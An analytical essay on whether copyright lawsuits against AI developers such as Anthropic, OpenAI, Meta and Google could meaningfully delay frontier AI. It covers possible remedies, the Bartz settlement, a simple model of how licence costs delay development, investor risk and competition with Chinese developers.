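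The most drastic remedy under US copyright law is a court order to destroy infringing copies and the articles used to reproduce them. In its complaint against OpenAI, the New York Times asked for the destruction of every GPT model and training set that contained its work. A judge could easily order OpenAI to delete a dataset. When Anthropic settled its own copyright case, it agreed to delete its pirated files but not its models.

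Before ordering a model destroyed, a judge would have to accept that its weights contain copies of copyrighted work, as the Munich court did, or that the model is a tool for making such copies. The judge would also have to decide that no milder remedy would be enough, even though OpenAI could offer to filter its output or pay. Regulators have made companies delete models before. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to delete the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. But Everalbum was a small company that had misled its users, and it did not have hundreds of millions of people relying on its models for their work.

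If a rightsholder wins a final judgment that a frontier developer's training was not fair use, it would have roughly a 95% chance of getting money and perhaps a 50% chance of an order limiting outputs. It might have a one in three chance of getting a dataset deleted and a one in ten chance of a lasting ban on training with its works. The chance that a court would order a current frontier model destroyed is probably around 1%. These estimates are subjective, and no rightsholder has yet won such a judgment against a frontier developer.

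### How Congress could undo a win

Fair use is part of an ordinary statute, so Congress could respond to a rightsholder's victory by amending it. Congress could declare training lawful, copy the European exception, or create a compulsory licence, which would pay creators but take away their power to refuse.

Congress has partly overridden a copyright ruling before. In 1993 an appeals court ruled that a repair company infringed copyright when its technicians turned on a customer's computer, because this loaded software into memory. The ruling alarmed independent repair firms. Five years later, Congress passed an exception for people who maintain or repair computers, but left the rest of the ruling in place.

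AI developers have far more money and political influence than computer repair firms, but film studios, publishers and record labels are powerful too. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed letting people sue companies that train AI on their work without consent. Congress often fails to act when rich industries disagree, so a court victory for copyright holders might well survive for several years. It would be least secure if it threatened to halt frontier AI, because developers would then have the strongest reason to lobby and the Justice Department would support them.

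### The price of losing

Ellen conceded in 2023 that a failed lawsuit can set a precedent that helps the other side. The American cases suggest this risk depends heavily on how far a case gets.

The authors' defeat in *Kadrey* did fairly little direct harm to other copyright plaintiffs. Chhabria's ruling does not bind other judges, and he told later plaintiffs which argument to make and what evidence to bring. But the ruling has hurt them indirectly, because developers and their allies now cite it together with *Bartz* as two findings that training is fair use, usually with less attention to Chhabria's reservations. The Copyright Alliance had to spend part of its brief explaining why Stein should not rely on either ruling.

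A loss on appeal would do far more damage. If the Second or Ninth Circuit held that training is fair use, trial judges in New York or California would have to follow it in every similar case. Through luck or care, rightsholders had a favorable case in the first appeal, which involved Ross. The company had copied a rival's work, tried to replace that rival and hired contractors who left clear evidence of copying. If a badly prepared suit against a popular chatbot had been appealed first, the law might be less favorable to rightsholders.

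For this reason, Ellen's plan to support many suits at once was riskier than he suggested. He wanted to fund Tony Trupia, who had no lawyer. Trupia might have lost without anyone noticing, but he might also have lost an appeal and set a precedent against other plaintiffs.

If AI safety advocates back a weak copyright case and it fails, they could speed up the AI development they wanted to slow. At present developers don't know whether their training is legal, and many buy licences partly to protect themselves. A final ruling in the developers' favour would remove that uncertainty and make it easier for them to raise money for larger models.

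### What an outside backer could add

The largest cases don't need money from AI safety donors. The New York Times reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024, about fifty times the total Ellen requested in 2023. Class-action lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings, and the *Bartz* settlement gave them good reason to bring more suits themselves. Even in Europe, where Ellen thought a small grant might get litigation started, GEMA, which collects more than €1 billion a year, filed its suit about a year after he published his plan.

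More money might not have helped the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* win. Their lawyers included Boies Schiller Flexner, one of the best-known litigation firms in the country. They could afford to commission a study of book sales but chose other arguments. A well-informed outsider might have helped in 2024 by urging them to take market dilution seriously. That advice would probably help less now, because copyright lawyers in the field have read Judge Chhabria's opinion, which gives the same advice.

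Another amicus brief on fair use would probably add little. In its litigation, OpenAI could quote from 20 supportive filings by librarians, law professors, investors and others. Sag's brief is a good model for an outsider who still wants to file. He supports neither party, states that nobody else paid for his work, and has written about this kind of copying for more than fifteen years. AI safety groups could match his independence, but few have anyone who knows copyright as well.

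Technical evidence is more promising, though it has to be gathered early. Judges decide summary judgment motions on evidence the parties have already collected, so it is too late to add an experiment to the current motions against OpenAI. A smaller plaintiff at the start of a case could still use an engineer to test how much of her book a model has memorised, though academic researchers are doing some of this work without being asked. Sag cites a July 2026 manuscript by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues on extracting passages of books from models that anyone can download.

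Advocates may have most to offer on remedies, which the briefs have mostly neglected while the parties argue about fair use. A judge who finds against a developer will need to know whether the developer can remove a novel from a trained model, how reliably a filter stops the model from reciting it, and how much retraining without it would cost. AI safety researchers study closely related problems, such as how to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about viruses, and could explain these matters in a short brief at very little cost. But they would have to answer honestly, and a filter may work well enough for most books.

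## How much delay a win would buy

A developer that loses a US copyright case will most likely have to pay, so the delay depends mainly on how easily it can afford the bill. The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with the *Bartz* authors. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much about every eight days.

### The *Bartz* settlement

After Judge Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but keeping a pirated library was not, Anthropic faced a trial over the library. It included six books by the three writers who sued. Even at the legal maximum of $150,000 a book, Anthropic would have owed them $900,000.

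That changed on 17 July 2025, when Alsup let the writers sue on behalf of other copyright owners in the same position. The *Order on Class Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes how Anthropic got the books. In early 2021, a co-founder downloaded 196,640 books from a collection called Books3. That June he copied about five million more from Library Genesis, or LibGen. In July 2022 the company took another two million from a copy of Z-Library, a pirate site that the FBI had shut down. Alsup thought it would be "straightforward" to prove the wrong done to the whole class.

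He kept the class fairly narrow, leaving out Books3 and the printed books that Anthropic had bought and scanned. A book also needed a standard identifying number and a timely registration with the Copyright Office. These rules and the removal of duplicates and foreign titles reduced about seven million files to 482,460 works.

The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025, before the trial planned for December. Anthropic had already asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification, and a win there could have left most of the authors with nothing. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, approved the deal on 20 July 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April, and there were only 350 timely, valid opt-outs,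 covering 1,802 works. When some authors complained that the sum was too small, the judge replied that their objections were "not grounded in a realistic assessment" of what a trial might bring, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). She also cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101 million.

In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. They kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, so the settlement gave Anthropic no licence for future models. Anthropic had to delete the pirated files, but a commentator quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* thought the company had won by not having to "break the models".

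Some authors who opted out are still suing. One group wants an injunction and up to $150,000 for each of nearly 500 works, or at most $75 million in total (Eagle Country). Anthropic argues that another set of opt-out claims missed the three-year deadline for copyright suits (Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*). Music publishers are seeking $3 billion for sheet music and songbooks, and are trying to stop the court from dismissing their case (Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*).

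### Could the damages have ended the company?

For a few weeks in 2025, a copyright case seemed like it might put Anthropic out of business. Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, saw "at least the potential for business-ending liability". Anthropic's own lawyers called the damages "potentially business-threatening", though they were trying to persuade the judge to pause the case.

Statutory damages for the 482,460 works could have fallen anywhere in a very wide range:

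| Damages per work | Total | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $0.36 billion | The usual minimum |
| about $3,100 | $1.5 billion | The settlement, before fees and costs |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | The maximum if the infringement was not wilful |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | The maximum if it was wilful |

In March 2025 investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, so it could not have paid the maximum of $72.4 billion. It might have struggled even to appeal. Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially "Business-Ending" Copyright Lawsuit* explains that a defendant who wants to postpone payment during an appeal usually has to post a bond for the full amount, backed by collateral and costing 1% to 2% a year. The yearly fee alone would have been $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion. A big enough verdict could therefore have crippled Anthropic before a higher court reviewed it.

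A verdict near the maximum was never likely, though. Judges often cut enormous awards and don't like bankrupting large companies. In 2019 a jury ordered the internet provider Cox to pay record labels $1 billion, but an appeals court later threw out the award. In *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in 'business-ending' damages* (Nolan, 2025), Luke McDonagh of the London School of Economics said the Trump administration would probably not let a ruling destroy an AI company. He also thought Anthropic could afford to pay authors a couple of billion dollars.

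He was right, and the settlement soon became much easier to afford. Anthropic was earning about $4 billion a year when Nolan wrote, so $1.5 billion was four and a half months of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, it was eight days of revenue, because Anthropic earned $16.8 billion that quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The settlement equals about five and a half days of that combined revenue.

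By October 2026 Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, so even the $72.4 billion maximum would have used up only 55% of it. Copyright damages were most likely to bankrupt a frontier developer in 2025, when Anthropic was young and short of cash. A verdict today would have to be many times larger to do the same harm.

### A simple model of delay

Revenue is a rough guide to whether a company can pay, but it doesn't show how far the payment would set back its next model. A simple calculation helps with that. Suppose a developer's training budget grows *g*-fold every year and licences take a constant share *s* of it. The developer then has only 1 − *s* of the budget left for chips, electricity and staff. It reaches any given level of spending on those things later than it would have without the licences, and the delay in years is:

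ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln *g*

For example, a developer that spends 10% of its budget on licences needs the budget to grow by about 11% to make up the difference. If the budget triples every year, that takes 35 days.

The delay depends on the growth rate. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Anthropic's revenue has been growing faster: it rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which would be about 4.4-fold over a year. The table shows the delay at both rates and at a round threefold.

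| Share of budget spent on licences | Growth of 2.4-fold a year | Growth of 3-fold a year | Growth of 4.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 44 days | 35 days | 26 days |
| 25% | 3.9 months | 3.1 months | 2.3 months |
| 50% | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 90% | 2.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |

A developer that pays 10% every year stays about a month behind where it would have been, and the delay does not grow. If it pays only once, it can catch up almost completely.

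Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power over several years. The *Bartz* settlement is about 0.2% of that, which at threefold growth gives a delay of around 15 hours. Paying the settlement price of $3,000 for each of five million books would cost $15 billion, or just under 2% of the commitments, and cause a delay of about six days. The comparison is inexact because much of that computing power will serve customers rather than train models, but the true share would have to be many times higher to delay development by several months.

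Many settlements together could be more serious. If all 121 suits filed by June 2026 ended in payments as large as Anthropic's, the total would be about $180 billion, which is more than Anthropic has. But most of the suits cover far fewer works than Anthropic's did, and the defendants include some of the richest companies in the world. Google's parent company alone had $350 billion in revenue in 2024.

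### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that only money limits a developer. If Anthropic can't find enough chips or electricity to spend its $131 billion on, paying authors might not delay its next model.

It also leaves out better algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Developers keep much of that progress even when their budgets shrink. If it continued at that pace alongside threefold growth in budgets, spending 10% of the budget on licences would delay a given level of performance by 18 days instead of 35. If developers spent 50%, the delay would be about four months instead of seven and a half.

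Other omissions make the model too optimistic about how quickly developers would recover. A company that pays out half its budget has less to spend on research, may earn less from weaker models, and may then find it harder to raise money. Its growth rate would fall, so the delay would increase every year. This effect could be large if the company paid out 50% of its budget, but very small at 1%.

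Finally, the model assumes that the developer can buy whatever data it needs. If an owner refuses to sell, there is no licence fee to slow the developer, so any delay depends on how much worse its AI model is without that owner's work.

### The price of all that writing

The best argument that data could become a major expense comes from Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel's *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (2025). They estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at very low wages, the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

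If developers really had to pay on that scale, the delay would be long. If data cost ten times as much as training, it would take up 91% of the combined budget, and a developer would fall about 2.2 years behind, assuming threefold annual growth. At 1,000 times, the developer would fall more than six years behind. This estimate supports the plan to slow AI through copyright more strongly than any other estimate of the price of training data.

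However, this is an estimate of what the writing cost to produce, and there is no particular reason for courts or markets to set the price at that level. A novelist has already written her novel and loses little by selling one more copy, so she may accept a few thousand dollars for a licence. If she asks for a year's wages, the developer can buy a different novel. A developer can also use the same data to train many models, which spreads the cost. Spending on training has kept rising since 2024, so data at the same price would be a smaller share of the total.

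Recent prices are far lower than the level Kandpal and Raffel had in mind. EFF's figure of $2.5 billion for the whole market in training-data licences equals two weeks of Anthropic's revenue at the 2026 rate. A legal defeat would presumably push prices up because developers could no longer threaten to take the material for free, but prices would have to rise enormously to reach that level.

For books, Anthropic has already found a cheaper option, which is to buy and scan them, as Alsup allowed. It started in 2024 and spent millions of dollars, often on second-hand copies. If a book costs $30 to buy and scan, which is only a guess, five million would cost $150 million. Anthropic now earns that much in less than a day. Not every title is for sale, but missing a few obscure books would hardly delay a frontier model.

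### How much do the books matter?

Developers have given courts different accounts of how much data they need. In September 2026 Anthropic told the judge in the music publishers' case that it had to collect essentially all publicly available text to build a general-purpose model, and that it had picked up song lyrics only as a by-product (PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026)). OpenAI's experts reportedly admitted that its models did not need news articles to learn general language skills.

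Both could be right, because a model may need an enormous amount of text without needing any particular part of it. In *Kadrey*, an expert for Meta found that adding a single book changed Llama's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06%, too little to distinguish from noise. Meta had an interest in that finding, since it made each author's contribution look worthless. But it is plausible, and it means that an order protecting three novelists would not slow Meta, though an order protecting every author might.

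The most direct evidence that losing books can hurt a frontier model comes from Anthropic. When the company stopped training on pirated copies, its models suffered a "performance hit", according to documents quoted in Alsup's certification order. Employees then looked for books at least as good as the old ones, which led the company to buy and scan books. Fear of copyright liability, or perhaps just a wish to obey the law, probably made some of Anthropic's models worse for a while, but a developer can respond as Anthropic did, by buying replacements.

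Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj, researchers outside the companies, measured the effect another way in *Cloze Encounters* (2025). They tested models from several leading developers on 12,916 books, some of which were in Books3, by giving each model a passage with a character's name removed and asking it to fill in the name. Books3 covers some publication years much better than others, which let them separate the effect of piracy from that of a book's fame. Models did significantly better on books in Books3, especially less popular ones. This is good evidence that models learn about particular books from pirated copies, but much weaker evidence that a model without those copies would be worse at programming or research, the abilities that worry AI safety advocates most.

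*The Impact of Copyrighted Materials on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa et al., 2025) compares Norwegian models trained on different mixtures of text, some including material from publishers. Books and newspapers tended to improve the models across a range of tasks, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse. If the same is true of frontier models, publishers of textbooks and journals have more power to slow AI than novelists do, even though novelists have brought some of the best-known cases. But there is much less Norwegian text online than English, so books probably matter more to a Norwegian model than to Claude.

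### Training on text that anyone may use

Researchers have now trained models on the kind of data Barnett worried about in 2022, and the models do not sound a century old. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Raffel and many others, 2025) is an eight-terabyte collection of public domain and openly licensed text. It draws on 30 sources, including old books, scientific papers, code, government documents and online discussions about programming.

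The team trained two models with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each, one on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as the models of that size in Meta's first two Llama families, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. They were good at factual questions and code but weaker on some tests of everyday common sense, possibly because few personal blogs or hobby sites carry an open licence.

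This result suggests that copyright won't stop AI, because a developer could lose every lawsuit and still build a useful model. But Meta released those Llama models in 2023, and they were small even then. By 2025 Alibaba was training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the larger of the two open-licence runs. A developer limited to eight terabytes of text would have to repeat it many times to train at that scale, and repetition becomes less useful after a few rounds. If a court restricted all developers to openly licensed text, it would probably delay frontier development, maybe by a year or more. But a plaintiff is unlikely to obtain such an order, because each copyright owner can ask a court to protect only its own works.

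Developers have also become less dependent on human writing. Microsoft trained Phi-4 (2024) largely on synthetic data (text produced by another model), and Phi-4 outscored the model that wrote much of that text on science and mathematics tests. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for right answers instead of having it imitate existing text. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used this method on problems whose answers a computer could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its R1-Zero model improved from 15.6% to 71% on a difficult mathematics competition.

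Neither method avoids copyright entirely. DeepSeek started with a model already trained on trillions of words of ordinary text, and Microsoft's synthetic data came from a similarly trained model. A rightsholder could argue that a model trained on an infringing model's output also infringes. Courts have not settled that question, and a plaintiff would struggle to trace her novel through two generations of models. These methods are still likely to reduce the delay, particularly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check much of the work.

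### Court time and AI time

Anthropic downloaded the first of the books at issue in *Bartz* in 2021. The writers sued in August 2024 and had a deal about a year later, which is quick for copyright litigation. Approval took another ten and a half months, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have since appealed against the approval, which may delay the payments further.

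The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and was still waiting for a ruling on fair use in November 2026, almost three years later. Training budgets grew about 25-fold in that time if they tripled every year, or about 13-fold at Epoch's slower rate.

Appeals would add to the wait. In *Ross*, more than 19 months passed between the trial judge's ruling for Thomson Reuters and the appeals court's decision. If Judge Stein ruled against OpenAI in January 2027 and an appeal took equally long, the appeals court would rule in late summer 2028, and OpenAI could then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Courts can also suspend an injunction during an appeal, so even an early win for the Times might have no effect on training for years.

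By the time a court rules, the models in the lawsuit may be obsolete. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model when the New York Times sued, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT 16 months later, in April 2025. An order to destroy it now would not slow anyone down. To cause a delay, an order would have to cover the newest models or restrict how OpenAI trains the next one, and the plaintiff would need evidence about systems that did not exist when the case began.

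Supporters of the lawsuits can reply that a case affects developers before it ends. A company worried about losing may buy licences, avoid risky data or have trouble raising money. Anthropic's switch to scanned books is an example of such caution, though it came in the same year that the *Bartz* authors sued, and executives may have had other reasons. The effect on investors should be easier to see, because by 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public.

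### What investors think of the risk

A company that sells shares in the United States has to publish a prospectus describing the main risks to its business. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks among its roughly 300 pages.

*Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how certain copyright doctrines apply to training. Three months earlier, one of Anthropic's lawyers had responded to the final approval of the settlement by saying that Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today". The warning is the more accurate of the two statements, and investors could sue if the prospectus were misleading.

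In City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Tamlin Bason called unresolved copyright suits a "central risk" to such IPOs because the potential losses are hard to estimate. If he is right, lawsuits could slow developers even if the plaintiffs never win. Investors who can't estimate a loss may demand a lower share price, leaving the company with less money for chips.

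So far the lawsuits do not seem to have reduced Anthropic's fundraising much. In November, it set a price range that would raise around $61 billion, potentially the second-largest share offering ever, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. The offering might have been larger without the lawsuits, but nobody can observe that. If fear of copyright claims had reduced the proceeds by 5%, Anthropic would have lost about $3 billion, twice the cost of the *Bartz* settlement but only a little over 2% of the money it already had.

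### What would cause a long delay

An injunction against a developer's current models would hurt the developer far more than any likely damages award. If a court ordered Anthropic to stop offering Claude, the company would lose over $180 million in revenue a day while still owing money for computing power. It would have to assemble new training data, then train and test a replacement. That might take most of a year, and customers could leave in the meantime.

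The average delay from a final judgment against a frontier developer depends on the chance of each possible result, given earlier, and the delay that result would cause. The delay lengths below are guesses that assume the developer can replace a deleted dataset quickly, a ban on training with the plaintiff's works covers a large collection, and rebuilding a destroyed model takes nine months.

| Result of a final judgment | Chance | Delay if it happens | Average contribution |
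|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 95% | 3 days | 2.9 days |
| Limits on outputs | 50% | None | None |
| Deletion of a dataset | 33% | 10 days | 3.3 days |
| Lasting ban on training with the plaintiff's works | 10% | 60 days | 6 days |
| Destruction of a current model | 1% | 270 days | 2.7 days |

The expected delay totals about 15 days for the developer that loses. Doubling the chances of both a training ban and the destruction of a model raises the total to about 24 days. These averages assume that the plaintiff wins and the judgment survives appeal, so the expected delay from backing a case that might fail is smaller. Most of the total comes from orders that courts rarely issue, so advocates who want delay should care more about remedies than about the size of the damages.

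Even an injunction can lead to a payment instead of a shutdown. In 2006 the maker of the BlackBerry faced a court order in a patent dispute that could have shut down most of its service in the United States. It paid the patent owner $612.5 million, and the service continued. A frontier developer in that position would offer rightsholders a great deal of money to keep its models online. It would face a long shutdown only if some rightsholders refused and it could not remove or replace their work.

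## Which developers and which kinds of AI would be slowed

Almost every copyright suit names one developer, so a win usually delays one company while its rivals carry on. That does little to slow the frontier. If two companies would each finish an equally capable model on 1 June and a court delays one of them by 15 days, the other still finishes its model on 1 June.

A group of writers including the journalist John Carreyrou sued Anthropic, Apple, Google, Nvidia, Perplexity and xAI in a single lawsuit, but a federal judge in California made them bring separate cases, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. Those cases could now have different outcomes and end years apart.

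### The worry about Anthropic

In July 2025, when the *Bartz* damages still looked as if they might bankrupt Anthropic, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the company had arguably behaved better than its richer rivals. It had spent millions of dollars buying and scanning books, which no competitor was publicly known to have done. Engineers at Meta had described the books in LibGen as "obviously pirated", and Mark Zuckerberg had approved using them. Yet if Anthropic settled and other judges excused the piracy as part of fair use, Anthropic could be the only developer to pay.

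One LessWrong reader responded, "either destroy the industry or don't, but don't destroy only anthropic." Another suggested, half seriously, that Anthropic should go to trial and lose on purpose to set a precedent against the whole industry. A third explained that this wouldn't work, because federal courts can decide only genuine disputes, and lawyers who faked one could be disbarred.

Lovely also noted that, days after Judge Alsup certified the class action, Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators", but he thought the region had $100 billion or more to offer. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September. The lawsuit probably wasn't the main reason Anthropic sought the money, since the round raised almost nine times the cost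 of the settlement and the company needed funds to keep up with its rivals anyway. Still, suddenly owing a large sum makes it harder for a company to turn down investors.

These are reasons to spare Anthropic only if it is safer than its rivals. Many people who worry about AI no longer think it is, and a statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026 called it "not a safe AI company". If they are right, slowing Anthropic is no worse than slowing any other developer. But if Anthropic is safer, a ruling that crippled it alone would send its customers, and probably some of its researchers, to less careful companies.

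Whichever side of that argument is right, punishing Anthropic alone would hardly slow the frontier, so the best cases for an advocate are those that could bind several developers. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the thirteen authors who lost to Meta asked Judge Chhabria in June 2026 for permission to appeal. An appeal could affect every developer sued in California, for better or worse.

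### OpenAI, Meta and Google

News publishers are suing Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Microsoft over 10.8 million works, about 22 times as many as the Anthropic settlement covered. On 6 November, Judge Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs from outsiders who want to influence the result, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

Meta won *Kadrey* but is still at legal risk. In May 2026 five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued the company and Zuckerberg, whom they accuse of personally authorising the piracy. They want money, an injunction and the destruction of all infringing copies (*Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Meta and Zuckerberg*, 2026). They filed in New York, but the case has moved to California, where Chhabria ruled that it was related to *Kadrey* (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred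 suit against Meta is related*, 2026).

That may suit the publishers, because Chhabria expects rightsholders to win with good evidence of market dilution. They have started to collect some, including the example of a writer who released three books in three months and forgot to delete an instruction asking an AI to make passages more like a named author's work. An anecdote like this is evidence that people use AI to write competing books, but not of how many sales anyone lost.

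Another 231 authors sued Meta in October over Llama and its newer Muse models. They allege that in 2025 Meta bought and scanned printed books under the name "Project Vellum" (PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026)). If that is true, Meta has adopted the method that Alsup allowed Anthropic to use, and an order to delete its pirated files would have little effect on it.

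Much of the case against Google, by contrast, concerns books it obtained openly. Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which two other publishers and Turow joined, accuses Google of training its Gemini models on millions of works it had received for limited purposes, such as Google Books. The complaint also covers web pages from pirate sites and behind paywalls. Association of American Publishers' *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Google* quotes an internal Google warning that using publishers' books this way risked "$10Bs-$100Bs in potential fines".

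Google could afford damages of $10 billion or even $100 billion. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported its first quarter with $100 billion in revenue in October 2025, so those sums would equal about nine days and three months of revenue. Either would probably have crippled Anthropic in early 2025. Damages of a given size therefore do the most harm to young developers with little cash, whatever their attitude to safety.

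Anthropic is also still a defendant, but in November 2026 a judge dismissed music publishers' claims against the company and Amodei over more than 20,000 songs. The publishers may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### Small developers and the cost of licences

A reader in LessWrong's 2022 discussion of artists' lawsuits warned that compulsory licensing would favour giant companies, which can pay for data or create their own. Carrier and Slater make this argument most fully in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (2025). They point out that nobody keeps a complete register of copyright owners and that most books still in copyright are out of print. Even the comments on a local newspaper's website belong to the people who wrote them. A developer would have to spend money finding owners before it could pay them.

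Google and Meta can avoid part of that expense. Their terms of service let them train on what people post to YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, each of which has more than a billion users. Google has also spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books, and Carrier and Slater think only the largest companies could repeat that.

Google's scans are a less secure advantage than in 2025, because the Hachette suit challenges that kind of reuse. *Bartz* may not help Google much, since Alsup approved the scanning of books that Anthropic had bought, whereas Google borrowed many of its books from libraries. But the general point about cost is right. If buying and scanning five million books costs $150 million, as guessed earlier, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up that has raised $50 million could not.

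However, start-ups of that size can't afford the computing power to build frontier models. Expensive licences would mostly hurt universities, nonprofits and companies like Ross that make specialised products, and the number of frontier developers would stay about the same.

If copyright litigation did somehow remove one or two frontier developers, the effect on safety would be uncertain but probably good. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and being careful slows it down. The fastest team wins, and if it was careless, it may cause a disaster for everyone. Adding teams can make disaster more likely, because each team has more rivals to beat and more reason to skip precautions. A smaller group of companies could also more easily agree on a slower pace,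 and a government would have fewer to inspect.

In the same model, though, hostility between teams also increases the danger, so two companies that hate each other might take more risks than four that get on fairly well. A very small group would also hold a great deal of power. If expensive data drove out universities and nonprofits too, fewer outsiders could check whether the surviving companies' AI systems were safe.

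### Would China take the lead?

Replying to Barnett in 2022, Chris Leong worried that copyright restrictions would slow responsible projects in the West more than less responsible ones elsewhere. This has since become a common argument in Washington against the lawsuits, and the Justice Department used a version of it in the OpenAI case.

Hwang and Levine (2025) write in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle* that the Chinese government helps developers get data by opening public records, setting up data exchanges and training people to label data. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to respect copyright but exempt models that aren't available to the Chinese public, including those for research and industry. DeepSeek disclosed in a paper that it had trained a model on books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. Hwang and Levine conclude that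 the government cares more about models' political output than about whose books they were trained on. They argue that American developers, meanwhile, could go bankrupt or move to countries with looser laws, such as Japan, Singapore or Israel.

Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy* adds that strict enforcement could backfire on rightsholders. If Chinese models won the world market because they had better data, China's looser treatment of copyright might become the norm.

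These arguments date from mid-2025, when bankruptcy was more likely than it is now. Their advocates also aren't neutral. Levine works for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose brief, according to Rijo, was one of 20 that OpenAI quoted in its support.

Chinese courts enforce copyright against AI companies, but the best-known cases concern what a model produces. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable because its service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court refused to order the deletion of training data because the company had not trained the model itself, and it awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, which is too little to make any developer slow down.

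American rightsholders can also sue Chinese developers in US courts. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Shanghai company MiniMax in California in September 2025. A judge there could restrict MiniMax's business in the United States but would have little power to stop it from training models in Shanghai.

So American developers do face stricter enforcement. How much this matters depends on how far ahead they are. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among them. Chinese companies also keep some models private, so the true gap may be smaller.

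If the American lead over China is six months, the expected delay from a final judgment against one American developer, estimated earlier at about 15 days, is about 8% of that lead. The lead itself would shrink by less, because another American company would probably be just as far ahead. The China argument is therefore weak if courts rule as they are likely to.

The objection about Chinese competition is much stronger if the lawsuits achieve what their supporters hope for. If courts limited every American developer to openly licensed text and delayed them all by a year or more, Chinese developers would probably catch up. They might slow down a little too, since some of them seem to learn from American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on the output of OpenAI's models. But a company that has been copying the leader can usually make progress on its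 own, though more slowly.

Many AI safety advocates reply that losing the lead would change little. If nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI, it is equally dangerous whether an American or a Chinese company builds it. A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it, for example by spending three months fixing a dangerous model while its rivals are still behind. The American lead does not improve safety if the companies that hold it would release the model anyway.

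This is a good reply to people who treat American leadership as a safety measure in itself. But a smaller lead can make the race more dangerous, because a company that expects a rival to overtake it soon has more reason to skip tests. People who fear that an authoritarian government could use AI to entrench its power also have a separate reason to care who is ahead, even if both countries' models are under control.

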